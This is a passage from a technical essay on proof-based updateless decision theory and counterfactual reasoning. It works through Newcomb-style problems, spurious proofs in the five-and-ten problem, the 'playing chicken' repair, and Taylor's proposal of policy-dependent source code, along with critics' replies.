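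In his version of Newcomb's problem, `world()` calls `agent()` twice, and the proofs are short. If both calls return "one", the payoff is 1,000,000, and if both return "two", it is 1,000. The agent can prove both statements without looking inside its own code, so it takes one box.

Two such agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma don't simulate each other forever, because each agent only checks a finite list of strings and never runs the world or itself. A commenter had worried that they would.

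Soares and Fallenstein call the general form of this method *proof-based updateless decision theory*. Dai's updateless decision theory chooses a policy, which says what to do after each possible observation, instead of a single action. The proof-based form goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to one of them. It allows proofs of any length, so it defines the best policy but cannot be run as a program.

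They apply it to the retro-blackmail problem, leaving out the system's chance to modify itself. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The search starts with 0, which paying doesn't lead to because the researcher would predict the payment and deploy the virus. Refusing does lead to 0, since the same algorithm would also refuse inside the researcher's prediction, so the agent refuses. Nobody has to decide whether to edit the researcher's old copy of the code.

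### Why the proof behind the choice comes true

The agent returns only one action, so every claim it proves about other actions starts from a false premise. Slepnev's main point is that this doesn't affect the claim the agent acts on. Suppose the proved claim with the highest payoff is "`agent()` returns one implies `world()` returns 1,000,000". The agent then returns "one", which makes the premise true. If the proof system is sound, the implication is also true, so the agent gets the 1,000,000 it expects, as the actual-world condition requires.

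The claim that taking both boxes yields 1,000 is also true, but only because the agent doesn't take both boxes. The claim that taking both boxes yields a billion is true for the same reason, and the agent would choose wrongly if it could prove that claim.

The agent can't prove two different payoffs for taking both boxes. If it did, the two payoffs would contradict each other, which would prove that the agent doesn't take both boxes. A few more lines would then prove any payoff for taking them, including one above 1,000,000. The agent would therefore take both boxes, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. One of the commenters worked through this argument in detail. It requires that `n` leave room for the extra lines and that the list of payoffs include a high enough number.

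The agent can't prove its own choice in advance either, unless the proof is so long that it leaves no room for more steps. With room for those steps, the agent could extend a proof that it would take one box into a proof of an enormous payoff for taking two. It can compare its options sensibly because it doesn't know which one it will choose. In the discussion of *Controlling Constant Programs*, a commenter added that an outside observer with a stronger proof system could still predict the choice.

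The guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. Another of Slepnev's commenters noted that no similar argument shows what the world would have returned if the agent had acted otherwise. A claim about what an action not taken would have led to means only that the agent found a proof of that claim.

### A world with no marked control variable

Control problems usually have a variable to set and a formula for how the result depends on it. Nesov points out that `world()` has no such variable. It takes no input, and its code completely determines its output, which makes it a *constant program*. The calls to `agent()` aren't variables either, because anyone can replace them with the agent's code, and then nothing in the program marks where the agent is.

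Marking where the agent's choice enters the world program can even mislead the agent. Nesov writes a version of Newcomb's problem as `world3(action)`, where the agent's choice is a parameter and the predictor runs `agent2()`, a different-looking program with the same output. Given this program, the agent may vary its choice while holding the prediction fixed. He recommends putting the agent's program back in place of the parameter, discarding the record of where it was inserted, and having the agent work out all the dependencies itself. The world program need not contain the agent's own code. It can use one equivalent program for the prediction and another for the choice, and the agent still controls both if it can prove that they return what it returns.

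Nesov calls this *ambient control*, because the agent acts through any part of the world whose behaviour it can derive from its own decision. Soares and Fallenstein consider it an advantage that the theory needs no procedure for finding the agent in its environment. A proof of what an action implies, if one exists, already locates the agent there.

### A comparer and a predictor

Slepnev and Nesov's posts don't work through a world that receives the agent's text as a string, but the method applies to one without changes. Take the comparer that stores the agent's text *s*, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

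```
def world():
    theirs = "C" if source(agent) == stored else "D"
    return pay[agent(), theirs]
```

The agent can reason as follows:

1. `source(agent)` and `stored` are two fixed strings. Comparing them character by character proves that they are equal.
2. The comparer therefore cooperates.
3. If `agent()` returns C, the payoff is 2. If it returns D, the payoff is 3.

The agent defects and gets 3. It uses the assumption about its output only in the third step, because what a program returns doesn't affect whether two strings match. If `stored` held some other text, the agent would prove payoffs of 0 and 1, still defect, and get 1.

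Now take Newcomb's problem with the predictor that interprets *s*, while the world calls `agent()` directly to get the choice. This time the proof has to connect the reader to the agent's output:

1. The interpreter and the direct call carry out the same instructions from the same starting point. If they agree after one step, they agree after the next, so they return the same value.
2. If `agent()` returns "one", the prediction is also "one", and the payoff is 1,000,000.
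3. If `agent()` returns "two", the prediction is also "two", and the payoff is 1,000.

The agent takes one box. The first step proves that two values are equal without finding out what they are. This is necessary because the agent couldn't trace its own run to the end. The trace would include a search through every string of up to `n` characters, so it would be far too long to fit within `n` characters.

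An opponent can also combine the two tests, cooperating only if the agent's text matches *s* and returns C when run. The agent proves that its text matches and that the test run returns the same action as the agent, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

| Reader | What the agent can prove about it | Proven payoffs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparer that stores *s* | The texts match | C: 2, D: 3 | D |
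| Predictor that interprets *s* | Its prediction equals `agent()` | One box: 1,000,000, two boxes: 1,000 | One box |
| Comparer that also runs *s* | The texts match, and the test run equals `agent()` | C: 2, D: 1 | C |

In the last row, the same opponent uses the same string in two ways. One result stays fixed while the other changes with the action, and nobody had to label them beforehand. The payoffs match those of output-only rewriting when every run of *s* counts as a call site. The method also shares the weakness of output-only rewriting against a comparer, because an opponent's designer who can foresee the defection will not store this agent's text.

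### Is it better than trying out constants?

If the logic gives the same results as rewriting only the agent's output, one might prefer to try replacing the calls to the agent with different constants, as one of Slepnev's commenters suggested. The commenter had hoped the algorithm would be useful in game theory, where the rest of the world does depend on the agent's source code. Slepnev conceded that his algorithm adds little, though he mentioned one benefit, that the agent will notice if the world calls an `agent2()` that provably returns the same value as the agent. But his aim had been to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider alternatives.

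Under Nesov's post, a user called Drahflow made much the same suggestion, and Nesov pointed to his example with `agent2()`. That is a good answer for worlds with hidden duplicates, but in the predictor's world above, constants cause a further problem. If the agent replaces only the visible call with a constant and then runs the world, the world runs the predictor, the predictor runs the agent, and the agent runs the world again, so the process never ends. The agent could avoid this by replacing the predictor's result too, but then it must already know that the predictor's run is a call site. It can learn this without running anything by proving that the two results are equal.

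Constants give the right answer wherever all the call sites are known, and they require one run of the world per action. The proof search, by contrast, takes time exponential in `n`, and Slepnev called it completely impractical.

Slepnev made a larger concession to a commenter who asked whether the solution breaks if the payoff depends on how long the agent thinks. He agreed that the solution is optimal only if the world depends solely on the agent's return value, and not on its running time or source code. He called the issue important and asked how far one could relax the restriction.

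The concession concerns the designer's question. In the comparer's world, the agent chooses the better action for its fixed text, whether or not that text matches, but it can't change the text. The predictor also inspects the source code, but it runs the code to get the return value, so the agent loses nothing there.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

False premises can still cause trouble if the agent acts on a proof before it has looked for better ones. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their agent searches for a proof of a claim of this form:

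"If the agent takes the 5, the payoff is *x*, and if it takes the 10, the payoff is *y*."

If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the 5. The claim that misleads it has *x* = 5 and *y* = 0:

1. Suppose this claim has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of the claim is then true, because taking the 5 does pay 5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10.
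3. So if the claim has a proof, it is true. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves the claim.

Every step is valid, and the agent receives the $5 it expects. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and the agent can't correct it by thinking longer. Replacing the call with the constant 10 would have shown immediately that taking the $10 pays $10.

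Slepnev's original agent doesn't make this mistake if `n` is large enough, because it completes its search and prefers the highest payoff. But he also imagined a more practical agent that would accept proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory. Writing as cousin_it, he examined such an agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where he credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The agent gets 5 if it returns 1 and 10 otherwise. It checks any proof it receives, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, it takes that action. A separate program supplies the proof, but it looks only for a proof that returning 1 yields 5 and returning anything else yields at most 5. By the same reasoning as above, it finds one. The proof is valid, so the agent accepts it, returns 1, and gets 5.

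In the comments, Nesov attributed the fault to the supplier, which skips the natural proof that 10 is available and keeps searching. An ordinary search would accept that proof.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it gives the payoff of 10. The natural proof gets longer because it has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof skips it and stays about the same length. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one first. As cousin_it also notes, if the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of the spurious proof. So a good result in one world doesn't show that the agent's reasoning is sound.

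One suggested repair is to give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action it considers is impossible. Slepnev objected that in Newcomb's problem the agent and the predictor's copy would have to use the same random number. Sharing the number amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, which the method was supposed to work out. With separate random numbers, the agent still has to work out how the two runs are logically related.

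### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov found a more reliable repair, which Slepnev used in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The new agent can consult an oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof of any length in a formal system. It proceeds in three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for every action. If some action has none, give up.
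3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step, known as "playing chicken with the universe", ensures that the system can't prove that the agent won't take a given action. If the system is sound, the agent never carries out this step, because doing so would make a proved statement false. Suppose the system proved that taking one box in Newcomb's problem yields 42. Since it also proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the first step, the agent would then take one box, which contradicts soundness. So 1,000,000 is the only provable payoff for that action. The rule leaves the comparer and the predictor's world as they were, since the proofs of those payoffs are still available.

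Slepnev also wanted to remove the limit `n`, which he called a magic constant because nothing in the world program determines how large it should be. With the oracle, he could define the best action relative to the formal system, and the agent takes that action whenever the system can prove which one it is. But no computer can implement the oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to express such agents as logical formulas instead of algorithms.

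The order in which the agent tries possible payoffs also matters, as Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows for a class of agents that use an oracle. For each action, the agent goes down a list of payoffs and keeps the first one it can prove. If it can prove that it won't take an action, every payoff for that action has a proof, so it keeps whichever comes first on the list. In the five-and-ten problem, the result depends on those first entries:

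| First payoff tried for the 5 | First payoff tried for the 10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The 5 |
| 5 | 10 | The 10 |

To guarantee the best choice whatever the actual payoffs are, the agent must start each list with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. An action it could rule out would then appear to have that value, so the agent would choose it, just as it would if it were playing chicken. Soares and Fallenstein's version gets this protection by working from the best outcome down.

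Benson-Tilsen nevertheless finds the device unsatisfying, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. If an agent immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, the rule may only raise that probability to an infinitely small amount.

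### Limits of proof

Even without spurious proofs, the agent needs proofs that exist and that it can find. If proofs are limited to length `n`, the agent can fail in a world so complicated that the proofs it needs are longer than that. The limit must also allow for proving that a comparer's stored text matches, which takes more characters for a longer text. A large `n` adds little to the length of the agent's own text, because a very large number can be written in few characters.

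Other agents that search for proofs create a more basic difficulty. Two identical agents with identical payoffs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each can prove that the other returns the same action. But Slepnev told a commenter that if the players' payoffs differ slightly, the agents are "back to square one". Their programs are no longer the same, so each would have to work out what the other will choose, by showing that the other will find a certain proof and won't find a proof of a higher payoff. Showing the second requires assuming that the other agent's proof system is consistent, which neither agent can prove if both use the same system.

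Soares and Fallenstein also apply the theory to a separate program that always returns Low. The payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. A proof system can easily show that the program doesn't return Med, so it can also prove that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. It can prove the same for High. If the theory considers Med before High, it ranks Med as the program's best option, although the payoff for Med is really 2.

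Playing chicken prevents this only when the theory analyses the agent that is using it. A proof that the constant program won't return Med doesn't change what the program returns, so nothing rules out such a proof. Slepnev had warned that if one agent tries to reason about another in this way, "it will fail miserably". The one-line defector `return "D"` has the same problem. When it plays a comparer that stores its text, an outside analyst can prove that cooperating would give it whatever payoff the analyst picks. Output-only rewriting avoids this problem and gives a payoff of 2.

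For Soares and Fallenstein, this raises the questions of what it means for a program that always returns Low to "choose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. They doubt that the logical consequences of a program's output are the right way to define counterfactuals.

Benson-Tilsen considers looking at other programs that really do return the alternative action and proving what payoff they get, which avoids the false premise that the agent itself returns it. This is rewriting both, and for the constant program it correctly gives 3 for High and 2 for Med. It works in what Benson-Tilsen calls a *behavioral* universe, a fair one in which any two agents that return the same action get the same payoff. The predictor's world meets this condition, but the comparer's does not, because every program other than *s* fails the match. Benson-Tilsen still keeps the assumption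 about the agent's own output, in order to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

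## Letting the source code depend on the policy

In 2020 Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that when an agent asks what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, it should suppose that it had different source code. The proof-searching agent, by contrast, never supposes that its source code is different.

### A robot that has read its own code

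Taylor's example is a robot that reads its own source code, a text called "A", and then chooses between two actions, X and Y. It takes X. Later it simulates A on everything it had observed before the choice, and the simulation also returns X. But when it chose, the robot believed it could take Y. To keep that belief, it seems to need a possible world in which A receives the same observations and returns Y, but no such world is coherent, because A's output is a fixed computation.

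One commenter objected that people think about hypothetical situations all the time without running into contradictions, because they keep the hypotheticals separate from their beliefs about the real world. Taylor replied that this separation doesn't help, because the contradiction is inside the imagined world, where A returns Y by assumption and X by calculation.

Taylor's own solution relies on the difference between source code and the policy it implements. Each program implements only one policy, though many programs can implement the same one. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been too, and it would have read something other than "A". A world in which the robot reads "B" and takes Y is consistent, as long as B returns Y. This solution extends the approach of rewriting both to the copy of the code that the agent itself reads.

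The robot's mistake was to hold fixed what it had read. Holding past observations fixed is usually safe, because what an agent has seen by a certain time depends only on what it did before then. For example, a chess player considering a different tenth move can leave the first nine as they were. Taylor drops this assumption for agents that learn their own source code. The robot read its code before it acted, but the code determines the action, so a different action implies that the robot would have read different code.

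The philosopher David Lewis called counterfactuals that run from a later event to an earlier one *backtracking*. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes two assumptions people make about them in Newcomb's problem. If choice is independent, the past is the same in all possible worlds, whatever the agent decides. If choice is contingent, the prediction is correct in all possible worlds, so it varies with the decision. Taylor lets the robot's code vary with its decision in the same way. A commenter called the source code more or less equivalent to the predictor in such problems. Taylor replied that learning "my source code is A" is much like learning that a predictor expects whatever A returns, so the two should lead to similar results.

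### From single actions to whole policies

It is not enough to change what the robot does on reading "A". Consider two programs that receive their own text as `me`:

```
def agent(me): return "X"
def agent(me): return "Y" if me == A else "X"
```

Here `A` holds the text of the first program. The second program is meant to be a robot that takes Y on reading `A`. But when it runs, it reads its own text, which isn't `A`, so it takes X like the first one. To take Y, a program has to return Y on reading its own text. The action therefore depends on the response to the new text, while the new text depends on the whole policy. This is why Taylor thinks updateless decision theory, which compares policies, is the natural theory to go with the proposal.

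A response to something the agent never sees can still affect its payoff if somebody tests that response. *coherent care*, an essay in defence of updateless decision theory, has an example with two transparent boxes. The small box always contains money. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. With the usual amounts of 1,000 and 1,000,000, the policies compare as follows:

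| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | Large box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Either choice | Full | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | 1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | Empty | 0 |

An agent that has just seen that the large box is full might calculate that taking both boxes would yield 1,001,000. No policy in the table yields that amount, because an agent that would take both never finds the large box full.

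Comparing policies does not by itself remove the original contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein consider a theory that calculates expected payoffs conditional on its own algorithm implementing a certain policy. If the algorithm implements a different policy, the condition has probability zero, and the old problem returns. Taylor avoids this problem by letting the algorithm vary along with the policy.

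### If there is no fact about the other action

Taylor also described an alternative, *counterfactual nonrealism*, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it receives. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider several possibilities and work out what follows from each, using the ordinary "if" of logic as the proof-searching agent does.

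Taylor illustrates the two kinds of "if" with a pair of sentences borrowed from philosophy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, given that somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is much more doubtful. A nonrealist agent chooses using only statements like the first.

Statements of the form "if A returns Y, then ..." are useful only while the robot doesn't know its own action. Once it knows that A returns X, they are all vacuously true, so they don't help to judge the choice afterwards. An observer with a faster computer may learn what A returns before the robot acts. The two can then disagree about whether the decision was good merely because one has calculated further. Taylor regarded this relativism as the view's main problem. The view also allows the misleading proofs that trouble proof-searching agents.

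It has another drawback in a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a coin. If the agent loses the toss, the predictor asks it for money. If the agent wins, the predictor pays it a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid after losing. Before the toss, the agent would want to be one that pays after losing. But once it has lost, an agent that reasons only from what it now knows refuses to pay.

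Abram Demski commented that nonrealism is hard to maintain consistently, because treating a program as a function from observations to actions already means accepting facts about what it would do if it observed something else. Taylor replied that a program's output on a given input is an ordinary logical fact, even if nobody supplies that input. That seems right for the program's behaviour, but it doesn't determine the payoff of an action the program never takes. *Embedded Agency*, which Demski wrote with Garrabrant, had also said that calling counterfactuals subjective, something the agent invents, doesn't remove the mystery.

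### Which text goes with cooperation?

The comparer is a hard case for policy-dependent code. To apply Taylor's idea to it with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, let *m* be the text that the comparer stores. A rule has to assign one text to the policy of cooperating with the comparer and another to the policy of defecting.

| The rule assigns *m* to | Payoff for C | Payoff for D | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
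| Cooperating | 2 | 1 | C |
| Defecting | 0 | 3 | D |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | D |

Cooperating earns 2 only if the source code is the stored text, *m*. Output-only rewriting gave 2 for C and 3 for D, but no rule of this kind can produce that pair, because *m* would have to both cooperate and defect. If *m* in fact cooperates, the rule cannot assign it to defecting. But the rule can still assign cooperating to any of the infinitely many other texts that cooperate, and then defecting looks better.

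An agent could treat this as uncertainty about its own code. Suppose *m* cooperates, and let *p* be the probability that the agent's code would be *m* if the agent cooperated. Cooperating is worth 2*p* on average and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate if *p* is above one half. If *m* defects, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth at least 1.

The proposal doesn't supply *p*. Demski asked why an agent's beliefs about which code goes with which behaviour should be any good if it adopts them before doing the reasoning that connects the two. Taylor wanted the agent to use everything it can work out by logic and set aside only its observations. But an agent that has worked out what *m* does still needs to know how likely it is to be *m*. *coherent care* describes a related drawback of updateless theories in general, which need starting beliefs but leave open which mathematical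 truths those should include.

Another commenter objected that the alternative source code is underdetermined, so there is still no definite answer to what would have happened. Taylor agreed that this theoretical problem remains, but wrote that the choice of alternative makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in some one can assume a family of programs. The choice makes no difference when a predictor just runs the code on the agent's actual input, since any code that takes one box on that input will do. With the comparer, almost every choice of code is wrong for an agent whose designer copied *m*.

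The same freedom exists for counterfactuals that have nothing to do with agents. A commenter gave the example "if the vase had not been broken, the floor would not have been wet". Adding "the vase is not broken" to everything we know creates a contradiction. We can look for a logic that tolerates contradictions, or avoid the contradiction by first deleting some of what we know, but different deletions can give different answers. The commenter accepted this as design freedom. That is reasonable for an engineer with a purpose in mind, but here the choice can determine whether the agent cooperates.

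### A minimal patch

A comment in *All of Darmani's Comments + Replies*, the page of a user who responded to the proposal, contains a rule for choosing the text. In the imagined world, the robot's code is A′, which is identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one form of policy-dependent source code, the one that changes the code least.

Darmani took the idea from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Pearl represents a situation as a set of variables, each of which depends on other variables and on background factors. Take the claim "if I had trained more, I would have won the match". Evaluating it requires three steps:

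1. Use what actually happened to learn about the background, such as the opponent's skill.
2. Set the amount of training to a higher value, whatever normally determines it.
3. Work out the result of the match with the same background as before.

Pearl's *twin network* represents the actual and the altered situation in one model, with the same background factors for both. Darmani and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning from fixed sets of variables to programs in general, using a simulation of predators and prey as a worked example.

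In the robot's case, the counterfactual should set the source code. Everything that depends on the code then changes too, including what the robot reads, what other readers receive and what the robot does. This rule meets the actual-world condition because the unpatched text goes with the action the robot actually takes. But if a comparer stores the agent's text, any patch makes the text it receives differ from its stored copy, and whichever action the agent actually takes comes out best, as before.

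Taylor also warned that inserting special cases is a "stupid" way to change a program, and that some environments could penalize it. Taylor had in mind the *Troll Bridge* problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason. Suppose crossing safely is worth 10, staying behind 0 and being blown up −10, and the troll reads the agent's source code and counts any built-in exception as a bad reason. An agent that stays behind evaluates crossing by adding the exception "cross this bridge" to its code. The troll would find the exception, so the agent values crossing at −10 and stays where it is. A program that crossed because it had compared the payoffs sensibly would get 10, but the agent never considers that program, and because it never crosses, it never finds out that crossing can be safe.

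### Worlds that differ in too much

Instead of patching the code, an agent could ask which world is most probable if its code returns the other action. Demski thought this could badly mislead the agent, because such a world might be very different from ours.

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and has learned to go left, which always pays 10, while going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine that its code would go right despite that experience. Perhaps code like that exists mostly in worlds where this repeated choice hardly ever arises, and in those worlds going right might well pay 100. The agent then goes right and gets 5 in the real world.

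Taylor answered that keeping the code fixed is at least as strange. If an agent that tries to maximise some quantity goes right, then going right might maximise that quantity, the agent might be maximising something else, or it might not be a maximiser. Keeping the code fixed requires the first of these possibilities, which Taylor found the hardest to imagine. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should instead expect to discover that its code isn't purely a maximiser's.

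Demski felt that this missed the point. How pleasant the imagined world is has little to do with the choice at hand, however natural that world may be. To make the worry more precise, Demski described a series of agents with built-in exceptions. The *N*th agent goes right if at least *N* turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/*N* of them. Suppose these agents' worlds vary a great deal, and one in ten offers far higher rewards than the real world can. Then at around *N* = 10, one of the agents probably lives in a high-reward world.

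Once the real agent has gone left more than nine times out of ten, its history looks like that agent's, and going right appears to have a very large payoff. It goes right until its share of left turns drops below the threshold, and then the cycle starts again. If left pays 10 and right pays 5, it would average about 9.5 forever, although it could get 10 by always going left.

Demski admitted to "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason, and the example depends on a convenient spread of rich worlds. Taylor conceded that the imagined worlds might be strange in a way that causes trouble. By the end, Demski found the proposal more plausible than at first but still expected it to fail because of this problem. A minimal patch avoids the problem by keeping the rest of the world the same, but it has the special cases that a troll can punish.

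### The code has a history

Demski suspected that the proposal only moves the contradiction further back, because supposing that the robot had B instead of A conflicts with the fact that its programmers wrote A. Taylor replied that a robot that reads "B" should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, so something must have gone differently for them too. This difference traces back to a different random event, different initial conditions, different laws of physics, or a different answer to the question of which agent one is.

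Pearl's method stops much earlier. It sets the code to A′ and leaves the programmers as they were, so in the imagined world they wrote A but the robot runs A′. The two versions give different payoffs if something else in the world also depends on what the programmers wrote. Here is such a case, constructed for the comparer. The programmers publish a cooperating text *s*. The opponent's designer downloads it and stores it in the comparer without checking what it does. The agent runs *s* and gets a payoff of 2. What would it have got by defecting?

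| Where the change begins | Agent's text | Stored text | Payoff for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own copy | Patched | *s* | 1 |
| In the programmers' file | Patched | Patched | 3 |

Patching the agent's copy makes cooperation look better by 1, while changing the programmers' file makes defection look better by 1. Someone with access only to the agent's copy can make the first change, and the programmers can make the second before they publish.

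Carrying the change back to the causes of the source code can also go wrong. Taylor compared the proposal to the smoking lesion problem, because both raise the question of what an agent's choice reveals about its origins. Suppose the lesion influences which source code the agent has. A patch leaves the lesion unchanged, so smoking still looks better by 1,000. But if the change extends to the code's causes, having code that chooses smoking is evidence of the lesion. If that evidence raises the probability of cancer, a loss of 1,000,000, by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the agent will abstain, although smoking does no harm.

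Philosophers face the same choice about human actions in a world with deterministic laws. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes two intuitions that seem incompatible. The first is that if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated. The second is that the universe would not have started out differently either. Many philosophers believe that giving up either intuition causes problems for causal decision theory. Gallow proposed a theory in 2023 that is meant to keep both, but Schwarz was not convinced. For the robot, a patch that appears from nowhere gives up the first intuition, and running the change back to the beginning of the universe gives up the second.

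Taylor elsewhere illustrated a problem with patches that appear from nowhere. In the example, a demon searches for violations of physics and will destroy the universe if it finds one. It will never find one, so it shouldn't affect anybody's decisions. But an agent that imagines each alternative action as a small violation of physics has to conclude that every action except the one it really takes would destroy the universe.

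### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Two years before the robot example, *On Functional Decision Theory* suggested something similar as a repair to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. In that theory, the agent supposes that a mathematical function has a different output from its real one. Schwarz suggested that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could be true, since some possible agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz saw no reason why that should matter.

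Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty of supposing a mathematical falsehood is technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't know which of the two is contradictory, whereas the robot has simulated its code and so does know in its own case.

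Schwarz draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime, accepts everything that follows, and rejects the supposition on reaching a contradiction. An agent that reasoned this way from a false claim about its own theory could conclude that the box is empty, that it contains a million and that it contains a round square. Schwarz adds that the agent's beliefs would no longer obey the laws of probability, because it would be certain of the basic facts of arithmetic and also of something they rule out.

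The two suppositions can lead to different decisions. In one of Schwarz's cases, a person is sure that having children would make their life miserable, but they value existing even in misery. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant staying childless, this person would probably not exist, so under the theory they should have children. If they suppose only that they themselves are the kind of agent who stays childless, their father's choice is unchanged, and they can stay childless and avoid the misery. This assumes that the supposed change in them doesn't also change the past. If they inherited their way of deciding from their father, the question about the code's history arises again.

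Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output for one problem leaves the theory's outputs for other problems unchanged. His own supposition doesn't settle that either, because many kinds of agent choose A here and differ elsewhere, as the constant program and the patched copy did against the 2013 contest's sample entry. Against the comparer, "the kind of agent who cooperates" covers both the stored text, which earns 2, and every other cooperating text, which earns 0. So the supposition removes the contradiction but does not specify which text the agent has.

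Schwarz did not intend the repair as an endorsement. He thinks someone threatened with ruin by a blackmailer should pay if the price is one dollar, since not being blackmailed is no longer an option. But an agent that supposes it is the kind that refuses may conclude that nobody would have blackmailed it. Replacing the false mathematical claim with a possible one therefore does not resolve this disagreement.

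### Later work

Taylor presented policy-dependent source code as an unfinished theory. Taylor argued that it only lacked details, whereas fixed-code counterfactuals were incoherent, which further work couldn't fix. Taylor later wrote that the proposal works less well than it had seemed at the time.

In the same comment, Taylor still endorsed a different approach based on *linear logic*, in which an argument uses up its assumptions as a purchase uses up money. Taylor used it to model the five-and-ten problem, aiming to describe an agent that has choices and believes that a particular program determines them. The logic describes a single real world, and the alternatives exist only in the agent's reasoning about it. This is closer to counterfactual nonrealism than to positing a world in which the robot has different code.

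*coherent care* avoids replacement texts by restricting what counts as a decision problem. It defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The function may depend on what the procedure would do in various situations, including ones that never arise, but not on the procedure's source code. One can then compare the results of different procedures, and two texts that implement the same procedure always do equally well. Under this definition, playing against the comparer is not a decision problem.
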